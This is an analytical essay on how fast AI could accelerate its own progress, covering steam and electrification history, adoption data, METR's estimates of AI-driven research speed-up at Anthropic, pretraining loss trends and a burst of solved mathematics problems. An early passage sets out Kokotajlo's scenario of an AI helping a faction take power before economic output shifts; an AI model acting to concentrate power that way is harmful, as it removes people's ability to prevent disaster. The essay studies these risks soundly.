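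The Industrial Revolution shows that an economy can escape a bottleneck by depending on it less. Land had limited output for thousands of years. In Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's data, England's population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750, yet land rents stayed almost flat, which suggests that land had become less important. Coal is a likely reason, since a mine supplies a lot of heat and power from a small area. For AI to make human labour less important in the same way, the share of income going to workers would have to fall a lot, and it has not fallen much so far in the 2020s.

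### Power can shift before output does

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to measuring or dating takeoff by world output. Output grows only after people have put new abilities to use, which may require new products, factories and years of competition with established firms. He cares more about when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI disaster, which could happen first. For example, a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still help a political faction take power. Governments might also keep their best systems secret, so that the economy hardly benefits.

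Conversely, an AI might gain decisive influence while scarce chips and legal restrictions kept economic growth moderate for several years. Under Christiano's definition, this could count as a slow takeoff, even though the important change was fast.

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still close to its old trend. Its growth became dramatic only in the 19th century. Someone who waited for a jump in world output would have noticed the shift in power more than a century late.

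One reply is that the acceleration was visible earlier in the leading countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 percent between 1700 and 1820. The growth rate had nearly tripled before 1700, and even 0.14 percent was fast by earlier standards. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example supported his view less than he had thought.

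## How long past technologies took to spread

A new technology raises output only after people put it to use, which took decades for steam and electricity. Many people who expect AI to change the economy slowly have these two cases in mind.

### Steam engines and horses

Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping out a mine in 1712, but factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, and ships and trains took about a century. Farmers still ploughed with horses two centuries after Newcomen. Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress points out that someone who saw the engine in 1712 might have correctly predicted that engines would power factories and ships and make horses obsolete, but would have been much too early in expecting this soon.

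The engines' limitations caused part of the delay. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a grindstone or a sawmill. For a while, the best way to power a factory with one was to pump water uphill to a waterwheel. Even Watt's more efficient engine was too heavy for a locomotive, so steam railways became possible only with high-pressure engines.

Farms needed a different engine because steam engines never became light enough for most fields, where heavy machinery damages the soil. Tractors spread only in the early 20th century, once farmers could buy internal combustion engines, which gave more power for their weight. Those engines needed refined liquid fuel, and the oil industry began more than 150 years after Newcomen's first steam engine.

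Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because trains carried goods between towns but not to farms or homes. An agricultural census of 1860 recorded an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". So a forecaster who judged engines by how many horses they had replaced would still have seen no effect after almost 150 years.

Crawford guessed in 2024 that the transition to AI would take decades. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, which was faster but still slow. He noted that AI still had little memory and "scant ability to plan or to fact-check". Some of these weaknesses have shrunk far faster than those of the steam engine. Steam engines took about seventy years to go from pumping to smooth rotary motion, while Claude Opus 4.6 was managing 12-hour software tasks within two years of Crawford's essay. The need to reorganise work is a better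 reason than these weaknesses to expect a long delay, and factory electrification is the standard example.

### Rebuilding factories around electric motors

Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. The economist Paul David described electricity's slow spread in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). In 1900, only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to David's figures as given in *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, an essay on his work.

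In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners stacked the workshops on several floors around the engine. Those who replaced the engine with a large electric motor kept the same belts and layout, and saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work required.

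Suppose power makes up 3 percent of a hypothetical factory's costs and wages make up 40 percent. A motor that halves the cost of power lowers the total cost of each product by 1.5 percent. If a new layout lets each worker produce a quarter more, wages per product fall by a fifth, which lowers the total cost by 8 percent. But the new layout may require a new building, and an owner whose old mill still works has a reason to put that off.

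David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War, as factories adopted electric power. This was nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Such delays may be getting shorter. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, observes that computers and communications technology raised productivity faster than early steam power did, and that AI could take effect sooner than earlier general purpose technologies.

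### AI as a normal technology

The most developed version of the argument from slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They divide the process into stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals then adopt the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages.

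Driverless cars show how the need for real-world testing can slow innovation. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But that loop took over two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers had to expand testing cautiously. In other fields, much of what an AI would need to learn is knowledge that employees have never written down, so each industry or even each company may have to go through the loop separately.

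Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. They have since put more weight on one possible exception, recursive self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity like this, though he added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

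In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly while institutions change slowly. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as changeable and want to study whether drug testing could become faster.

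### How quickly AI has spread

By some measures, AI has spread faster than any earlier technology. About 40 percent of American adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Sean Seyer, a historian of technology quoted in *Is AI the most rapidly adopted technology ever?* (Thomas, 2026), felt safe calling AI the fastest-spreading technology Kansas had ever seen.

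Narayanan and Kapoor object that these figures count everyone who has tried AI, however little they use it. A computer was also a major purchase, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free. They are especially critical of a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Curious people will try a much-discussed app right away, but they take longer to change how they work. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. Growth later picked up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

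Their best evidence concerns *thinking models*, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically with GPT-5, which switched to a thinking model automatically when a question called for it, so people who had been slow to change their habits no longer needed to.

AI adoption looks more modest when measured by how much people use AI rather than by the number of users. Slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, put generative AI's share of American work hours at between 0.5 and 3.5 percent. If it makes workers 25 percent more productive in those hours, total labour productivity rises by only 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, also calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life".

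Even so, a share of up to 3.5 percent of work hours is high for such a new technology. Electric motors still drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery some twenty years after the first generating stations. The comparison is rough, since hours of work and mechanical power are different measures, but it suggests that intensity of use, as well as the number of users, has grown faster for AI than it did for electricity.

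Revenue is another sign of how deeply people have adopted AI, because they rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Anthropic announced in 2025 that its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion in August, doubling about every three and a half months. Few companies of that size have grown so fast. However, one company's sales can multiply while AI remains a small part of the economy, so revenue growth is better evidence about the money available for research than about how much work has changed.

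### Spread and improvement

A technology can spread and improve at very different speeds. Cornish engineers kept improving the steam engine while the textile towns of northern England stayed with Watt's older design. If AI can speed up AI research, a laboratory could produce its next model sooner just by having its own staff use AI, even if hospitals, courts and factories elsewhere changed nothing.

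The history of steam and electricity is much better evidence that AI will change the economy slowly than that AI itself will progress slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, since their argument allows for arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods. They disagree with people who fear a fast takeoff mainly about whether such progress would matter much before the rest of society caught up.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts that people and institutions will adapt slowly, but treats this as a source of danger. Its thought experiment compresses the century of technological change after 1925 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If research speeds up tenfold and governments don't, they will have a tenth of the time to respond to each new weapon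 or political crisis.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against an AI that its developer already uses internally. Kokotajlo argued that such a system could shift power before it affects the economy. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come from deployment, but if he is right, the decades that other organisations take to adapt are no reason to expect decades of warning.

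Narayanan has a better argument about the laboratories themselves, based on software engineering. By September 2026, AI could write nearly all the code at many companies, but he found that they were releasing software only moderately faster, not at the explosive rate people had once expected. He expects the same in AI research, because people will still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. This evidence is more relevant than that from the electric motor, since AI research consists largely of writing and testing software. But it comes from companies where people still do that remaining work, so it can't show how long AI will be unable to do it.

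### What laboratories need from the rest of the economy

Slow adoption could still slow down AI research indirectly, through money, data, electricity and chips.

Laboratories pay for research with sales and with investors' money, and investors expect sales eventually. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion this year and earns $5 billion. If its costs triple each year while its revenue doubles, the yearly shortfall grows from $5 billion to $20 billion and then to $70 billion. Investors might cover the first two and refuse the third. Weak demand would therefore limit research spending only after a delay, and perhaps abruptly. So far revenue has grown fast enough to attract enormous investment, even while AI's share of working hours was still small. If programmers and a few other groups will pay enough, a laboratory can fund its research without the whole economy reorganising.

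Slow adoption can limit the data AI learns from, but how much this matters depends on the task. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it in real settings. For driving or medicine, this makes slow adoption a serious obstacle to improvement. It matters much less for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many answers and a laboratory can generate practice problems itself. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify. They see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work, and report that in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. AI research involves both kinds of work, so laboratories can supply part of the data they need but probably not all of it.

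Electricity and chips are a more physical constraint, because power stations and chip factories take years to build however clever the software is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stopped them, which would take about six years at its growth rate of 4.5-fold a year. It also estimated that better algorithms made training three times as efficient each year, so the two together multiplied effective computing power by 13.5 a year. If the supply of hardware stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the yearly gain would fall to threefold, which is much slower but still extremely fast compared with steam engines.

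### Faster ideas and slower experiments

Science is one field where we can see what happens after people adopt AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain and studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

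A researcher who saves seven hours in a 45-hour week does the same work in 38 hours, and gets about 18 percent more done if all the saved time goes back into work. That is a large gain from a new tool, but it does not come close to doubling the pace of research.

The extra work also doesn't turn directly into discoveries. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly half of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test them all. With AI, it comes up with fifteen and tests eleven. It has 50 percent more hypotheses but only 10 percent more results, and after a year 48 hypotheses are untested. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and to checking results, including the AI's output.

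Another study suggests why ideas and drafts speed up first. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific use. AI can help with both immediately, but it can't make cells grow faster or free up telescope time.

More than half of the scientists did not report a growing backlog, so one isn't inevitable. AI would probably clear a backlog most easily where the tests run on a computer, as they do in AI research, although the supply of chips still limits how many of those experiments can run.

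## Tests for an accelerating loop, applied to past cases and to AI

A tool can save researchers a lot of time without starting an accelerating loop. The historical cases suggest five tests for such a loop, and each test has possible results that would count against a loop.

1. *Feedback*: the output is an input to its own improvement. To check this, change the quality of the output and see whether the pace of improvement changes. If engineers with ten-year-old versions would make progress just as fast, there is no loop.
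2. *Share*: the output supplies a large part of that input. A loop multiplies people's own progress by about $1/(1-k)$, so a $k$ of 0.05 adds only 5 percent. A case fails if researchers could give up the product and lose only a few percent of their pace.
3. *Shortening*: doubling times shorten over several doublings. Doublings that take 12, 9, 7 and 5 months pass. Doublings that take 12, 12, 6, 6 and 6 months fail, because the pace changed only once.
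4. *Outside help*: outside spending and labour do not explain the speed-up. Steady growth in research effort produces steady progress, so only faster growth in effort can explain an acceleration. If spending and the technology both went from doubling every two years to doubling every year, the money is explanation enough.
5. *Ceiling*: no fixed input stops the process early, which here means within ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement. A physical limit six doublings away would count against a loop, and so would a shortage that has already slowed it.

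In the table, "yes" means that the case passes.

| Case | Feedback | Large share | Shortening doublings | Outside help ruled out | No early ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship size | No | No | Sped up, few doublings | No, buyers' money | No, demand lagged |
| Building height | No | No | No, bursts and halts | No, rents and wealth | No, rents |
| Steam engines | Yes, via coal and iron | No, people designed them | No, bursts | No, shared designs | No, heat limit |
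| Machine tools | Yes | No, mechanics' skill | No long record | Doubtful, customers' ideas | Unknown |
| Chips | Yes, weakly | No, people did the research | No, steady | No speed-up to explain | Yes, so far |
| World economy before 1900 | Yes, via population | Yes | Disputed, weak early data | Yes, nothing is outside it | Yes, until births fell |

A case has to pass all five tests to count as an accelerating loop. Only the world economy fails none of them outright, and its result on the shortening test depends on ancient population figures that are partly guesswork. Chips fail the share test despite their high research returns.

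### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI passes the feedback test because developers use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. Its share of the research is harder to measure, partly because people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI tools. Tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI, yet they believed it was making them faster.

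The tools have improved greatly since then. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

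METR then carried out the most thorough outside study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The main result, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

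Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI by itself makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and stress that reaching it takes more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If research effort equals $\sqrt{KL}$, as in the earlier model, the amount of thinking, $L$, has to rise 2.9-fold for effort to rise 1.7-fold.

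In the formula $1/(1-k)$, a factor of 1.7 corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.4. AI would then pass the share test, although progress would still slow to a stop if people stopped working. The formula is rough because it assumes each unit of progress always brings the same amount of further help.

The uncertainty is large enough to change the conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up, $k$ would be about 0.07 at the low end and 0.6 at the high end. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

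Even at 1.7, the result surprised people who had expected a fast takeoff. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from the model used by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Some of their new forecasts come from the old model, restricted to the simulated histories that match METR's estimate. These forecasts deserve less confidence than the measurement, because the model had just made a large error about the present.

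Anthropic's safety policy contains a similar test. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two parts: progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold. But a single lasting doubling of the pace would meet the first part of the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while an accelerating loop would have to keep raising the pace.

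### The fall in pretraining loss

Language models first go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the pace of progress in this kind of prediction is key to understanding advances in AI. He published measurements of how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code, which was kept out of their training.

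Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token (a word or part of a word), find the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses (lower is better) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

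Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. By November, nine months at the faster rate had lowered the loss by about 0.117. That would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate, so OpenAI was about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend. The change is a clear acceleration, but the lead is too small for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

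AI progress doesn't yet pass the shortening test, because the fitted trend has one break followed by a straight line. An accelerating loop should make the line keep getting steeper, and nine months of data can't show whether it does.

A simpler explanation comes from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then used computing power it had been unable to use without a working method. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier.

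A rough calculation supports part of this explanation. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91. gw's reading of the chart suggests that the model at 0.76 was GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, or a close relative. If so, a steady fall between those dates would have been about 0.04 a year, which is twice the old slope but only about a quarter of the new one. A long delay followed by catching up could therefore account for much of the steepness, but this explanation gives no reason to expect the fast rate to continue once the stored-up improvements run out.

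The measure itself may also have changed. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new *tokenizer* (the program that cuts text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict. The loss per token then rises by 11 percent, for example from 0.91 to 1.01, even though the model is no worse. An uncorrected change in 2024 could have hidden progress in the earlier period and made the old slope look too flat, but it couldn't by itself explain the fall after February 2026.

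Mowshowitz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspects that the whole shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's text sample is small. The sample consists of code, so a developer could also lower the loss by adding code to the training data, without improving prediction in general.

Another difficulty is that pretraining accounts for only part of what a model can do. The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*,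 studied downloadable reasoning models and found that, among those with the same loss, capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores for downloadable models in general.

OpenAI's loss falls seven times as fast, but its models have not improved seven times as fast at the tasks people test. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report from Techkoll, describes a METR note on why the loss breaks its trend while two indexes of capability do not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

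### One change of pace or several

Unlike the loss, the Epoch Capabilities Index includes the effects of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the index and three other measures of progress. The researchers fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months.

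Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, namely the index, METR's time horizons, and a combined score for mathematics. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. This fits a one-time advance that also raised the rate of progress, but several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well.

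The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers had not trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other kinds of work may have been slower.

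The unit of measurement may explain part of the speed-up in time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023, and the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. The horizon would have grown unusually fast over that period even if underlying ability had improved steadily.

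The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came later, and it may have had the same cause as the one in 2024. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger began in 2024, separates the index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the best models are not now improving at four times the original rate. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, adopted a year later.

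METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now, which leaves some room for this. The disagreement is about what has happened since. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots Anthropic's scores and finds that they also fit a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public models could believe there was a jump without a steeper slope afterwards. But he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, because their scores continue to rise faster than the old trend.

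Anthropic's version of the index rose by about 15 points a year before the break and about 29 after it. This is good evidence that the change was more than a single jump, but not that the rate is still rising. If the cause was the late arrival of reinforcement learning, the rate should stay near 29 or fall as the easiest gains run out. If AI's help is growing, the rate should keep rising, to something like 40 and then 60. Another year or two of scores should distinguish between these explanations, provided the index isn't changed.

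### Thirty-two solved mathematics problems

The most dramatic jump of 2026 was in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved within six months during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in any one year was four.

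The years-of-progress method gives a minimum size for the jump. Mathematicians solved at most 31 of the problems in those 34 years, or 0.91 a year. The lead over the old trend is therefore at least

$$D = \frac{32}{31/34} - 0.5 \approx 35 \text{ years},$$

where 0.5 is the half-year that the new results took. AI Impacts would class this as a moderate discontinuity. If every earlier year had matched the record of four, the lead would still be 7.5 years. However, the calculation treats 32 separate results as one advance. Taken singly, each solved problem is worth only about 1.1 years of progress at the old rate.

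The jump in theorems doesn't establish a loop, however one counts them. Most theorems do nothing to speed up the training of the next model, so counting them doesn't measure the input a loop needs. The skill that produced them may well help with AI research, but one would have to measure that help in a laboratory. The count also covers only one six-month period, so it can't show a series of shortening doublings.

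Steady improvement can produce a burst of this size. Suppose the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve, and a model's ability rises by one standard deviation every six months. If it starts three standard deviations below the average problem, the model solves about 2 new problems in the first half-year, then 14, 34, 34, 14 and 2. The number solved per half-year rises seventeenfold within a year, although ability improves at a constant rate. OpenAI's loss figures are compatible with a threshold of this sort, because loss fell only from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4 and a model that could do important new mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

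Some of the jump may also come from applying far more work to a backlog of problems. A difficult problem may have had only a few specialists working on it in any year, while a laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model on all 100 problems at once. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would run out in about 13 months, after which this measure would fall to zero no matter how capable AI had become.

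A change in what counts as a solution is a weaker explanation for the jump in solved problems. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples, which can be easier than general proofs, made up a smaller share of the AI results (a fifth) than of the human results of the past decade (a quarter). The jump is strong evidence that AI has become much better at mathematics, but it is weak evidence about what caused the improvement.

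### Spending and fixed inputs

AI spending has grown enormously, and this is the most obvious alternative to a loop as an explanation for faster progress. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But if the Capabilities Index rises by a fixed number of points each time spending doubles, steady fourfold growth would produce only steady progress. For spending alone to make progress 1.9 times as fast, its growth would have had to increase from about 2.1-fold a year before October 2025 to fourfold a year since.

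Larger training runs do not seem to be the main cause. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, including some that were the best in the world at the time, and outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Lorica reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

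Outside help can also come from the chips that laboratories use for experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company can improve its algorithms by buying more of it and testing more ideas. METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up implies that such spending plays a small part. But the estimate is a judgement based largely on redacted evidence, which makes outside help the hardest of the five tests for the public to check.

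On the ceiling test, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Laboratories are also getting more work out of their hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of work AI agents can do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. More efficient software delays a chip shortage but does not prevent it.

Human judgement may be the scarcer input. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next involves similar judgement, and reinforcement learning is harder to use there because nobody can quickly check whether a choice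 was right. If people must keep making these choices, their pace will limit the whole process even when AI does everything else.

If AI took over all the research, the result would depend on research returns, $r$, and estimates of $r$ depend on how companies measure algorithmic progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that growing computing power can make $r$ look too high, because some methods work much better in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The methods of 2025 would have needed $10^{26}$ to reach the same performance, so algorithms seem to have become 3.3 times as efficient. But on a run of $10^{25}$ operations, the size the company used in 2025, the new methods match what the old ones would achieve with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$.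 The gain at constant computing power is therefore only 2.5-fold.

Davidson concludes that the correction is probably too small to slow an intelligence explosion significantly. But in this example it lowers the estimated growth rate of efficiency, and therefore $r$, by about a quarter. An $r$ of 3 would remain far above the threshold, but Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 would fall to about 0.8, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the results of such smaller runs, which would show how large the correction is.
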